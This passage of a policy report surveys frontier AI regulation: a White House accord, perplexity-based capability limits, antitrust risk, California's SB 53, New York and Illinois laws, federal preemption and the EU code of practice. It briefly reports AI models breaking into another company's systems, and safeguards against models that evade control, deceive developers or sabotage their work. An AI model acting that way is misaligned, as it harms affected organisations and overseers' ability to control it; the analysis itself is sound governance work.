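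The accord allows for later legislation, stating that over time "it may make sense to codify these steps". But Trump opposes federal AI legislation, and Johnson said after the lunch that the House's earlier proposals had been "rendered obsolete" by advances in the technology. The new Congress, in which Democrats control both houses, may disagree, though Trump could veto a bill. For now, the federal government is using the accord in place of a law.

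### Proposals to limit the pace

None of these pledges sets a common limit on how capable models may become. The Seoul text comes closest, but each company chooses its own thresholds and decides whether it has reached them. By July 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic had each called for something stronger and published a plan for regulation. In *AI’s biggest rivals converge on AI regulation*, Constantin (2026) found that they agreed on independent testing and a US-led body, but not on how large a role the US government should have.

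A company can also slow down by itself. According to Rugaber and colleagues, Altman said on the day of the accord that OpenAI was "pacing our progress, which includes sometimes not training a model". The day before, it had halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns. But a developer that holds back alone may lose ground to its competitors, which is the main argument for a joint limit.

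On 30 November 2026, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The Next Web described their plan in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. Developers could go past each limit only after showing that they had adequate safeguards, and the limits would change over time. Altman and Brockman added that they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control.

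Their suggested yardstick is perplexity, which comes from the same measurement as the pretraining loss that Pachocki favours. A model reads a test text and, at each point, assigns a probability to every token that could come next. If *p* is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, then

loss = average of −ln *p* over all tokens

perplexity = *e*^loss

A model that gave every correct token a probability of one quarter would have a perplexity of 4, as if it were guessing among four equally likely options. At a probability of one half, the perplexity would be 2. Lower perplexity means better predictions, so developers would have to show their safeguards before going below an agreed limit.

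Unlike a compute threshold, perplexity also registers gains from more efficient training methods, as long as they make the model better at predicting text.

Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied on 4 December. He published Anthropic's own perplexity figures and offered to work with OpenAI, but objected to perplexity as the measure. He argued that it does not reflect reinforcement learning, is easy to game, and would push companies to do more reinforcement learning. A developer close to the limit could leave its base model unchanged and spend the money on that training instead, producing a more capable product with the same score.

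Perplexity depends on the test text and on how a model divides words into tokens, so companies would have to agree on a common procedure. They would also need an outside party to test unreleased models, since otherwise each developer would be reporting its own score. A handful of companies that want a limit could probably solve these problems. The objection about reinforcement learning is harder to answer, and it probably rules out perplexity as the only measure.

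A joint limit also faces a legal obstacle. On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI business, alleging that the companies' leaders formed an illegal agreement among competitors by publicly supporting an AI slowdown (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*).

US antitrust law generally lets a company slow its own work, but it restricts agreements between competitors that restrain trade. A deal to hold back better products can look like such an agreement even if the motive is safety. Public statements in favour of slowing down are fairly weak evidence of an agreement, because executives can hold the same opinion without coordinating. If companies signed a limit like the one Altman and Brockman propose, they could no longer argue that they hadn't coordinated. They would have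 to argue that the limit was lawful because its benefits outweighed the harm to competition.

White House backing would not guarantee the companies immunity from antitrust law. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), the Supreme Court held that informal approval from officials gave oil companies no immunity for fixing prices, because Congress had specified how companies could obtain immunity. The accord's regular meetings on safety standards are less risky than a cap on capability, since competitors in many industries set standards together, but they still carry some antitrust risk because they bring competitors together.

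Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver to cover safety talks, while Altman had said that safety work need not wait for one. Most of the antitrust experts who responded to the US Chamber of Commerce for *AI & Antitrust* in November opposed a formal exemption but would welcome guidance from regulators. Guidance could reduce the companies' legal risk in meeting to discuss testing methods. It would give much less protection to an agreement to limit their models' capabilities, since private plaintiffs could still sue. If Congress set that limit by law, the companies would not need an agreement with each other.

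## Published safety frameworks under US state laws

Companies had stopped publishing new safety frameworks under the Seoul pledge well before California made them compulsory. The December 2025 edition of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve companies with a published framework, the same number as in March. California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires every large frontier developer to publish a framework and follow it.

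The Emerging Technology Observatory's *California SB 53* (2025) reprints the act, including the legislature's reasons for passing it. The legislature acknowledged that the major developers already published frameworks voluntarily, but concluded that not all of them reported consistently or fully enough to protect the public.

### What the developer must write

SB 53 deals only with catastrophic risk and leaves problems such as biased hiring tools and addictive chatbots to other laws. The act defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve one of three things: expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; a cyberattack or serious crime that the model commits without meaningful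 human oversight; or a model that evades the control of its developer or user.

A large frontier developer's framework must describe how the company approaches ten subjects:

1. using national and international standards and industry best practice
2. setting thresholds for dangerous capabilities and testing models against them
3. applying safeguards when a model reaches a threshold
4. reviewing the tests and safeguards before releasing a model or using it extensively inside the company
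5. using third parties to assess risks and safeguards
6. updating the framework
7. protecting unreleased model weights from theft or tampering
8. identifying and responding to critical safety incidents
9. making sure that staff carry all this out
10. managing catastrophic risk from the company's internal use of its own models

The state requires the company to choose its own thresholds and safeguards instead of setting them itself. Those choices are binding because the attorney general can seek a penalty if the company breaks its own framework. As a side effect, a cautious lawyer has a reason to remove numbers from the next version, since a precise promise is easier to break than a vague one.

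The company must review its framework at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version with a justification within 30 days. No official has to approve the change.

The framework covers the company as a whole. Developers must also publish a model report, which California law calls a transparency report, by the day they release each new frontier model. Every frontier developer must list basic facts such as the model's languages, intended uses and restrictions. Large developers must also summarise their risk assessments, the results, how much outside evaluators were involved and what else they did to follow the framework. A developer can include all this in its system card, the technical document that many companies already publish with a new model.

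Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, a large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using its models internally. These assessments matter because a company may use a model in its own research for months before anyone outside can try it. The summaries are confidential and exempt from the state's public records law.

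Companies may black out trade secrets in the published documents, as well as anything whose release would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as they safely can. They must also keep the full text for five years, so a regulator or court could still ask for it.

### Whistleblowers and fines

Since the state has no inspectors inside these companies, it depends heavily on employees to report problems. SB 53 bars frontier developers from punishing a "covered employee" for reporting a breach of the act or a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk. The protection covers reports to the attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible colleague. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, give the person who made a report monthly updates, and share the reports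 with officers and directors every quarter. In court, an employee has to show only that the report probably contributed to the retaliation. The company must then prove, to a higher standard, that it would have acted the same way without the report.

The weak point of the whistleblower protections in California's SB 53 is their narrow coverage, which is limited to employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on a product team who discovers a problem may not qualify. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, argues that late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened the safeguards that critics had wanted. "Illusion" is too strong, because California's general whistleblower law still protects other employees who report violations of SB 53, although they have less protection if they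 report a danger that breaks no law.

A violation can cost a large frontier developer up to $1 million, depending on severity, and only the attorney general can sue for the penalty. For a company just above the $500 million revenue threshold that counts as large, the maximum is about 0.2% of a year's revenue. Penalties for several violations could add up, but the publicity would probably hurt the biggest developers more than the fine. The penalty clause doesn't apply to smaller frontier developers, even though they must also publish model reports and report incidents.

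### One framework matched to the law

Anthropic was the first major developer to publish its plan for complying with SB 53, on 19 December 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). The company had had a published, voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy since 2023, but for California it wrote a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, introduced in *Sharing our compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act* (2025). The table matches some of the framework's main parts to the statute.

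| Subject in SB 53 | Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework |
|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | Section 2.4 sorts models into risk tiers for cyber offence, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, and for sabotage and loss of control |
| Safeguards | Describes how Anthropic mitigates each of these risks |
| Internal use | A tier within sabotage and loss of control deals with models that automate AI research, which developers do mostly in-house |
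| Incidents | Sets out how the company would respond to a safety incident |
| Updates | Section 7.1 promises a justification within 30 days of a material change, as the act requires, and adds a changelog |

The risk categories in the first version closely follow California's definition of catastrophic risk. In March 2026, Anthropic added early tiers for harmful manipulation, a risk that the EU's code of practice includes but California's definition omits. A developer can evidently use one document for both California's law and the EU code.

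Anthropic revised the framework again in June and July. According to the changelog, both revisions changed the threshold for automated AI research, the June one "to better reflect the underlying threat model". *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026), a study of how developers change their frameworks, found that Anthropic had withdrawn the three earlier versions from the site that hosts the framework, so readers can't check what the changes meant in practice. SB 53 requires companies to publish the modified framework but not to keep the old one online.

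The split between two documents also affects what California can enforce. Anthropic once promised in its voluntary policy to pause training under certain conditions if the required security was not in place. It dropped that unilateral promise in version 3.0 of the policy, released in February 2026. A breach of the voluntary policy isn't necessarily a breach of the framework that Anthropic published for the state.

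### The first eleven months

All five American frontier developers have published frameworks. The table shows their latest versions as of September 2026, from the collection that Zhu assembled.

| Developer | Latest documents | Explanation of the latest revision |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy 3.4 (8 July 2026); Frontier Compliance Framework 2 (24 July 2026) | Marked-up text for the policy; changelog for the compliance framework |
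| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework 2 (15 April 2025); Frontier Governance Framework (28 May 2026) | Changelog for the Preparedness Framework |
| Google | Frontier Safety Framework 3.1 (17 April 2026) | Changelog |
| Meta | Advanced AI Scaling Framework 2 (7 April 2026) | Changelog |
| xAI | Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework (30 June 2026) | None found |

All five had published something before the act, so SB 53 can't be credited with getting them to start. The collection contains no framework from Mistral or any of the five Chinese frontier developers. The act does not exempt foreign companies. Alibaba and ByteDance both earn far more than $500 million a year, but either would have to publish a framework under the act only if it had trained a model above the compute threshold.

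The low grades that Stelling and colleagues gave twelve frameworks in 2025 came before the act took effect. Zhu asks a different question: when a company changes its framework, can a reader tell from the company's own explanation what changed? Zhu traced 710 commitments through twelve revisions at seven companies. For eight of these revisions the company had published an explanation, and those eight contained 392 material changes. For 118 of them, the explanation didn't mention the change at all. For another 134, it mentioned the general type of commitment but not what had happened to it. This gives a strict and a lenient measure of silence:

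strict rate = (118 + 134) / 392 = 64%

lenient rate = 118 / 392 = 30%

Across all twelve revisions, three quarters of the changes to existing commitments weakened, removed or relocated them. On the strict measure, companies left 70% of weakenings unexplained, compared with 52% of strengthenings. The strict rate was 60% for revisions before SB 53 took effect and 67% afterwards. Twelve revisions are too few to conclude that the law made things worse, but there is no sign that it helped.

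Claude models, which are made by one of the companies in the study, did much of the coding under Zhu's direction, and no second person checked it independently. Other Claude models gave similar results on a sample, so the broad pattern is probably sound, but the exact percentages deserve some caution.

Individual changes show the strengths and limits of a yearly review. Meta used to promise not to release a model that reached its "high" risk threshold. It now allows release if safeguards lower the risk, and says so in its changelog. Google removed the example "2x" from its threshold for models that speed up AI research, and announced that it had "sharpened" its definitions. Microsoft used to discuss improvements to its framework every six months. In February 2026 it changed this to at least every twelve months, which is the legal minimum, and explained that it was aligning with regulatory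 obligations.

xAI's record is harder to square with the act. Between its December 2025 and June 2026 versions, Zhu counted 44 material changes, of which 24 weakened, removed or moved a commitment. One replaced a numerical limit, a dishonesty rate below one half on a test called MASK, with a general statement about acceptable risk. Zhu found no published explanation of any kind, although SB 53 requires a justification for material modifications. The act doesn't define "material", however, and Zhu's test applies to single commitments rather than the framework as a whole. Zhu doesn't accuse xAI of breaking the law.

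Within six weeks of California's law taking effect, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that the company's own framework required (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). OpenAI had rated the model "high" for cybersecurity risk. According to the Midas Project, that rating triggered extra protection against a model that deceives its developers or sabotages their work.

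OpenAI replied that the extra safeguards applied only if a model also had long-range autonomy (the ability to work independently for long periods), and that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked it. It admitted that the framework's wording was ambiguous and pointed to a clarification in the model's safety report. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode didn't find the wording ambiguous. The Midas Project added that OpenAI couldn't prove the model lacked such autonomy, since an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model already topped global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. OpenAI says it has no definitive test for long-range autonomy and relies on proxies.

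OpenAI could have avoided the dispute by amending its framework, which SB 53 lets a company do and justify afterwards. Instead, it put its interpretation in the report on the model at issue. A court might still accept that interpretation. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) notes that it is legally unclear what counts as violating one's own framework, and a statement about compliance is lawful if the company made it reasonably and in good faith.

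The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and no fine under SB 53 had become public by early December 2026. National Law Review's *California's SB 53* (2026) explains that from January 2027 the Office of Emergency Services will publish yearly summaries of critical safety incidents, and the attorney general will report on whistleblower disclosures. Both will be anonymised, so they may show how often problems arise but not at which companies.

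*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) describes SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for later policy, in which the state trusts companies to design their own practices and public bodies check their claims. So far the companies have mostly done their part, at least on paper. But the paper says California needs to strengthen its capacity to evaluate models and make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents.

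### What New York and Illinois add

New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on 19 December 2025, on condition that legislators amend it. IAPP's *The new frontier* describes how a March 2026 amendment brought the act's definitions, duties and penalties into line with California's. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

The main addition in New York's law is a supervisor, a new office within the Department of Financial Services that can make rules. The office could therefore ask for more detail in frameworks without a new statute. California divides the work among an emergency office that receives reports, a technology department that recommends new definitions and an attorney general who sues, and none of them can issue general rules on what a good framework contains. New York also allows fines of up to $3 million for repeat violations, but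 it has no equivalent of California's special protection for whistleblowers.

Illinois's law also requires a yearly independent audit, starting in 2028. California lawmakers had removed a similar requirement from SB 53, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* finds the three laws otherwise nearly identical.

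Together, these measures will require a developer to publish a framework, answer to a specialist office and pay an auditor to check its work. *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation*, from the GW Regulatory Studies Center, describes this combination as comparable to the EU's AI Act. The paperwork is comparable, but California, unlike the EU, gives no regulator the power to take a dangerous model off the market. John Bailey argues in the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) that mandatory transparency is the right starting point because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. The revisions that Zhu traced suggest a weakness in this argument, because flexible rules that let a company adapt to new risks also let it loosen its commitments.

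### Why companies that fought earlier bills accepted these

OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047, a California bill that would have exposed developers to lawsuits over catastrophic harm. Governor Newsom vetoed it in 2024. State legislators then shifted from liability towards transparency (Carnegie Endowment, 2025), with new bills that would require documents the leading companies were already writing.

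Anthropic endorsed SB 53 before it passed, saying the bill would formalise practices that Anthropic and many other companies already followed. Such a law also reduces the commercial disadvantage a company faces when it spends money on safety tests that rivals can skip. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* makes this point, describing the act as levelling the playing field more than creating new duties.

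OpenAI took longer to support state regulation. It lobbied against SB 53 in 2025 and warned Newsom in a public letter that small companies couldn't absorb the costs of compliance. By mid-2026 it backed all three state laws, and in August, after its own models had broken into another company's systems, it asked California for more regulation. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes Darren Kimura, who runs an AI control company, on a less flattering explanation, which is that costly rules can form a "moat" that protects established companies from newcomers. Kimura adds that the protections may still be necessary. The libertarian magazine Reason criticized the company more bluntly in *The age of stupid—and self-serving—AI regulation is here!* (2026).

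The moat theory fits OpenAI's later request better than it fits the existing laws. Start-ups with less than $500 million in revenue don't need a framework, and writing a model report costs little compared with training the model. Mandatory monitoring throughout training would cost much more, and could protect large companies from competition if lawmakers extended it to small ones.

A stronger reason may be that OpenAI wants Congress, in exchange, to write the three state laws into federal law and then stop states from adding their own. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) sets out this "reverse federalism" proposal, which would also strengthen CAISI, the Commerce Department's model-testing centre. If Congress agreed, OpenAI would accept duties it mostly meets already and would no longer risk facing stricter state laws.

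### Whether Congress should replace the state laws

Preemption is when a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. The Trump administration has wanted preemption of state AI laws from the start, but Congress has not provided it. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. That December, Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* (2026) warns companies that some state laws may face such challenges. A president can't repeal a state law by executive order, so the administration needs either a court victory or an act of Congress.

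SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it, and California can let developers follow an equivalent federal rule on incident reports instead of the state's. The act also bars California's cities and counties from passing new rules on catastrophic risk.

One argument for a national rule is that a rule in California can change the model that everyone else gets, because developers can't afford a separate training run for each state. An essay in the Yale Journal on Regulation contrasts developers with pig farmers, who can build new pens to meet one state's standards. In *The Regulatory State(s)*, Patrick McLaughlin of the Hoover Institution compares a patchwork of state rules to the many tolls that slowed shipping on the medieval Rhine. *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* (Londono 2026), a commentary on Senator Maria Cantwell's federal framework, argues that a federal statute would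 help only if it replaced the state rules.

These arguments are weaker against the three existing laws than against ones a state might pass later. SB 53 has no rules on how to train a model. A developer can publish one framework and use it in all three states, and one yearly audit could satisfy Illinois's law without changing anything for users elsewhere. If a state capped training compute or banned a capability, the argument about separate training runs would be strong.

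Supporters of state laws see agreement among them, though critics call them a patchwork. The Institute for Family Studies' *Patchwork or Consensus* reviewed state AI laws from 2023 to 2025 and concluded that they could serve as a template for a federal law. CSIS finds a similar consensus on frontier models, with bills in Michigan and Massachusetts also built around published frameworks. States also have a practical advantage because they have passed laws while Congress has not, and a mistake in one state's law is easier to correct than one that binds the whole country. A fair democratic objection is that three states with large economies can in effect set national policy without the consent of voters in the other 47.

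As of 4 December 2026, members of Congress had made three major proposals. *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), published by the AI policy publication Transformer, compares them. Each proposal would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up model evaluations and let the government block dangerous models.

| Proposal | Sponsor or status | What distinguishes it |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Representative Lori Trahan | Sets no binding federal safety standards |
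| MONITOR Act | Senator Adam Schiff | Requires approval before an advanced model's release |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft with one Republican backer | Puts government evaluators inside companies; makes developers liable for models' unintended actions against third parties; allows limits on how fast capabilities grow |

All three go well beyond SB 53, since California can fine a company but not stop a release. None would override stronger state laws, so they would set a national minimum that states could add to. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to start.

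Anthropic circulated a different bill in Congress, and Politico published it on 16 October. The Next Web reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) that safety advocates found it weaker than the main bill before Congress. Under Anthropic's bill, evaluators would not need a licence, and the government could block a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. It would also override some state laws. Anthropic responded that this wording was "not precise enough" and that it would rewrite it.

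A broad federal preemption clause could cancel New York's rulemaking power and Illinois's audits while putting less in their place. A company that supports SB 53, California's law, can still gain from a federal law that freezes regulation at about that level. It is more useful to compare a federal bill with what all three states will require by 2028, when the Illinois audits begin, than with California's law alone.

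Trump could also veto any bill. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, sees the threat of a veto as a chance to pass light rules that address the main concerns, since the Democratic majority can't pass stricter ones without his support. That compromise would probably include preemption of state laws, which the administration wants most and the three leading proposals leave out. Without a compromise, Congress would need a two-thirds vote in each house to override a veto, and the state laws would stay in force.

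## The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models

A developer that signs the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice sends its unredacted safety framework and a detailed risk report on each of its most advanced models to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models. California's officials see the full text of a safety framework only if they ask for it.

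### The duties behind the code

The AI Act places its duties on "providers", the companies that put a model on the EU market, wherever they are based. Article 53 requires providers of every general-purpose model to keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build products on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the model's training content. Open-source models are exempt from the first two duties unless they have systemic risk.

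Article 55 covers only models with systemic risk, which the act presumes a model has if it was trained using more than 10^25 operations. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists four extra duties for providers of these models: evaluating the model, assessing and reducing systemic risks, tracking and reporting serious incidents, and keeping the model physically and digitally secure.

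The act gives little detail on how to do this, so the AI Office appointed independent experts to write a code. They produced three drafts in nine months before the final version of 10 July 2025. The OECD counts more than 1,000 participants in the drafting, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, then confirmed that the code was an adequate way to show compliance.

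Developers can show compliance in other ways, but signing the code is supposed to be easier. For signatories, the European Commission focuses its enforcement on whether they follow the code. A developer that doesn't sign must explain how it complies and why its method is adequate. In *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (2026), Christoph notes that non-signatories can expect more requests for information and will have to answer in more detail.

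According to Covington's *AI Office publishes final version of the Code of Practice* (2025), the AI Office also promised that for the first year it would not treat signatories as having broken the code if they didn't carry out every commitment straight away. That promise expired on 2 August 2026.

Following the code is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance with the law, according to the code's own objectives, which are reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer*. CSET therefore overstates the benefit of signing when it describes a "presumption of conformity", which means that regulators assume a signatory complies. The act reserves that presumption for formal European technical standards. The AI Office could still find that a signatory had broken the law, although it would be awkward to punish a company for following a document the Commission had approved.

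Signatories can withdraw from the code at any time, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. The AI Office will review the code at least every two years, and signatories will have to sign again if there is a new version.

### What a signatory hands over

The transparency chapter is the lightest of the three. It centres on a standard form for documenting a model. According to the European Commission's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, each item on the form is marked for a particular reader. An insurer that builds a claims assistant on the model, for example, gets some items. Others are for the AI Office or national authorities, which see them only on request.

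The copyright chapter requires companies to set out in a single document how they comply with EU copyright law. Clifford Chance's *Copyright compliance under the EU AI Act for GPAI model providers* (2025) summarises the measures. Signatories agree to collect only content they can lawfully access, respect rightsholders' machine-readable refusals, try to prevent infringing outputs and give rightsholders a way to contact them. The chapter encourages companies to publish a summary of their compliance document but does not require it.

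The safety and security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk, and it is by far the most demanding. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the full text, including these deadlines:

| Document | When the AI Office receives it |
|---|---|
| Safety framework, unredacted | Within five business days of the company's final approval, which must come at least two weeks before release |
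| Model report, unredacted except where national security law forbids it | By the day of release, or up to 15 business days later if an interim report comes first |
| Updated report on the company's most capable models | At least every six months, with some exceptions |
| First report of a serious incident | Within 2 days for major disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death and 15 for other serious harm |
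| Later incident reports | Every four weeks until the company resolves the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that |

Suppose a new signatory plans to release its first model with systemic risk on Monday 1 March 2027. It must approve its framework by 15 February and give the AI Office the text by 22 February. The model report is due on 1 March. If the AI Office believes the company is acting in good faith, the company can send a short interim report first and the full one by 22 March, three weeks after release. The company doesn't need the AI Office's approval at any point before release.

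The framework has to cover four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. For each risk, the company sets measurable tiers of capability, including at least one the model has not reached, and estimates when a model will reach the next tier. If the company finds a model's risks unacceptable, it may not proceed until it has reduced them.

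As in California, the company writes its own criteria. But the EU code requires the company to justify them to the regulator and to include a safety margin for errors in its tests.

The model report explains why the company considers the model's risks acceptable and what would change that judgment. It contains all relevant test results, with at least five randomly chosen inputs and outputs from each evaluation. The samples are useful because an average score can't show whether a model failed a hacking task or refused to try it. The report also outlines how the company plans to develop the model over the next six months.

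The report also covers changes that could affect risk more widely, such as a new design that greatly improves computing efficiency. Regulators who rely on compute thresholds need this information, which developers rarely publish.

The company must include any available reports from outside evaluators, or explain why none took part. After release, it must give some independent researchers free access to the model, including a version with the fewest safeguards. It may not retaliate against researchers who follow certain rules, and normally can't delay their publications by more than 30 business days.

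The code doesn't require signatories to protect a model from theft if anyone can download a more capable one. This makes sense, because a thief would gain nothing. But the exemption covers more closed models now than it did in 2025, as open models such as Moonshot's Kimi K3 approach the frontier.

The public sees much less of this. Signatories publish summaries of their frameworks and model reports only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks, and they may remove sensitive commercial information. California's law gives the public a firmer right to read a framework, while the EU code gives the regulator a fuller text.

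### Which frontier developers signed

The European Commission's September list has 21 full signatories. Besides the four frontier developers, they include large technology companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and IBM, and smaller European developers such as Aleph Alpha and Black Forest Labs. The table shows the status of the eleven frontier developers under this code and a separate one on labelling AI-generated content.

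| Frontier developer | General-purpose code | Labelling code |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI | All three chapters | Signed |
| xAI | Safety and security chapter only | Not on the list |
| Meta | Refused | Signed |
| Alibaba, ByteDance, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Zhipu AI | Not on the list | Not on the list |

Google signed the code with reservations. Its president of global affairs, Kent Walker, said he worried that the act and the code could slow AI development in Europe (Kroet, *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code*).

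Meta went further, arguing that the code restricted innovation and that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI". Joel Kaplan, its chief of global affairs, also complained that the code created legal uncertainty and went well beyond what the act required. The code does include some measures that the act doesn't mention, such as free access for outside researchers and six-monthly reports. But a company that doesn't sign the code gains little legal certainty, because it has to work out for itself what the act's short clauses mean.

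Meta's later conduct suggests it didn't object to every part of the code. The eighth commitment in the safety chapter divides responsibility for risk inside a company. Executives manage the risks, a separate risk officer monitors their work, auditors test whether the system works, and a board committee or similar body oversees it all. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) traces this arrangement to good practice in other safety-critical industries.

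Fourteen months after Meta refused to sign the code, Mark Zuckerberg drafted a White House accord with nearly the same structure. The accord is stricter in one respect, because it always requires an external auditor. The important difference is that results go only to the company's own directors under the accord, while the code also sends them to a regulator. Copyright may also have contributed to Meta's refusal, since the accord doesn't deal with it.

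Bruegel, a Brussels think tank, considers copyright the hard part of the code. It argues that developers can comply with the other two chapters at almost no extra cost, since their models can fill in the transparency forms and they already run safety checks. But copyright rules reduce the data available for training and make it more expensive. This argument is consistent with xAI's criticism of the copyright provisions as an overreach when it signed the safety chapter, but doesn't explain why xAI also declined the transparency chapter.

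xAI has to show that it meets its transparency and copyright duties in some other way. Meta has to do so for all its duties, including those in Article 55 if it offers a model with systemic risk in the EU.

The five Chinese frontier developers have the same duties for any model they put on the EU market, but there is little sign that they are meeting these duties by another route. The AI Accountability Lab, a research group in Dublin, searched for the training-content summaries that the act requires from every provider. *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reports only one from a Chinese company, MiniMax.

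Some summaries may exist that the lab missed, since it found even the American ones hard to locate. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Neither fact is likely to explain the missing summaries for the newest Chinese models. The AI Office may struggle to put pressure on their developers. It can order a model off the EU market, but it can't recall the copies of an open model that people have already downloaded.

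### The Signatory Taskforce

The AI Office chairs a Signatory Taskforce, which first met on 30 January 2026, where signatories discuss how to apply the code. *AI model developers see EU launch task force for code of practice* (Bertuzzi, 2026) lists OpenAI, Google and Microsoft among the members and says they coordinate on guidance, technical developments and research. At the fourth meeting, on 17 July, members discussed the safety and copyright chapters, according to CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations*.

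Such a group is useful because the code uses terms like "state of the art" and "appropriate", and companies need to know how the AI Office interprets them. It also gives signatories regular access to their regulator and an early chance to influence its guidance. Neither Meta nor civil-society groups have a seat, although civil-society groups can reach the AI Office through a separate advisory forum.

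### Why the labelling code attracted so many more signatories

The Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content had 266 signatories on 18 November 2026, over twelve times as many as the general-purpose code. It helps companies meet a different part of the AI Act, which requires machine-readable marks on AI-generated content and visible labels on deepfakes. The section for companies that supply generative AI systems has 103 signatories and the section for organisations that use them has 219, so 56 signed both.

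About half of the first 190 or so signatories were small and new companies, according to the European Commission. The list also includes Lufthansa, the luxury brand Bulgari, the National Bank of Romania and several Greek news sites.

The labelling code has more signatories than the general-purpose code, mostly because more organisations have a reason to sign it. Only companies with a general-purpose model have reason to sign the general-purpose code, and few companies train one, whereas any newspaper or advertising agency that publishes AI-generated images may have a labelling duty. Frontier developers signed the two codes in similar numbers. Five signed the labelling code, while four signed the whole general-purpose code and xAI signed part of it.

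Small companies also have more to gain from the labelling code. National authorities enforce many of the labelling rules, so a company working in several countries could face different interpretations of the same duty. The Commission promises that the code will count as a way to show compliance whichever authority is responsible. This matters less to developers of general-purpose models, who deal mainly with the AI Office.

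Timing probably helped too. The labelling duties applied from 2 August 2026, and authorities could enforce them from the same day. Systems already on the market had until 2 December to add the marks, according to a European Commission press release (2026). Developers of general-purpose models, by contrast, had a year between the start of their duties and the start of enforcement.

Meta's signature of the labelling code shows that it doesn't reject all EU codes. Marking an image is a narrow technical task that doesn't show how the company trained the model or whether releasing it was safe. The labelling code doesn't require Meta to account for its training data or send the AI Office a confidential risk assessment of its best model. The signature therefore isn't evidence that Meta is moving towards signing the code for general-purpose models.

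### What the AI Office can do

Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has been able to demand what it previously had to ask for. Christoph describes three powers that build on one another:

1. Under Article 91, it can require a provider to hand over documents and information.
2. Under Article 92, it can evaluate a model itself if that information isn't enough, or if its scientific panel of 60 independent experts warns of a systemic risk. It can appoint outside experts to do the work and request access through a programming interface or to the source code.
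3. Under Article 93, it can require the provider to comply with the act or reduce a risk. It can also restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

At the second and third stages, the AI Office can first hold a "structured dialogue" with the company. If the company offers to fix a systemic risk, the Commission can make the offer legally binding and close the matter. EU competition authorities often settle cases in a similar way.

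The Commission can also fine companies up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the fixed sum matters only for companies with a turnover below €500 million. Christoph puts the maximum for Google's parent company, Alphabet, at more than €9 billion, thousands of times what California can fine a company for a violation.

Article 101, which governs fines on general-purpose providers, also applies the 3% ceiling to companies that withhold information or refuse access. Christoph gives a lower ceiling for these failures, 1% of turnover or €7.5 million, but those figures come from Article 99, which covers misleading answers to national authorities. Under the lower ceiling, a company with something to hide would risk a much smaller fine for refusing an inspection than for failing one.

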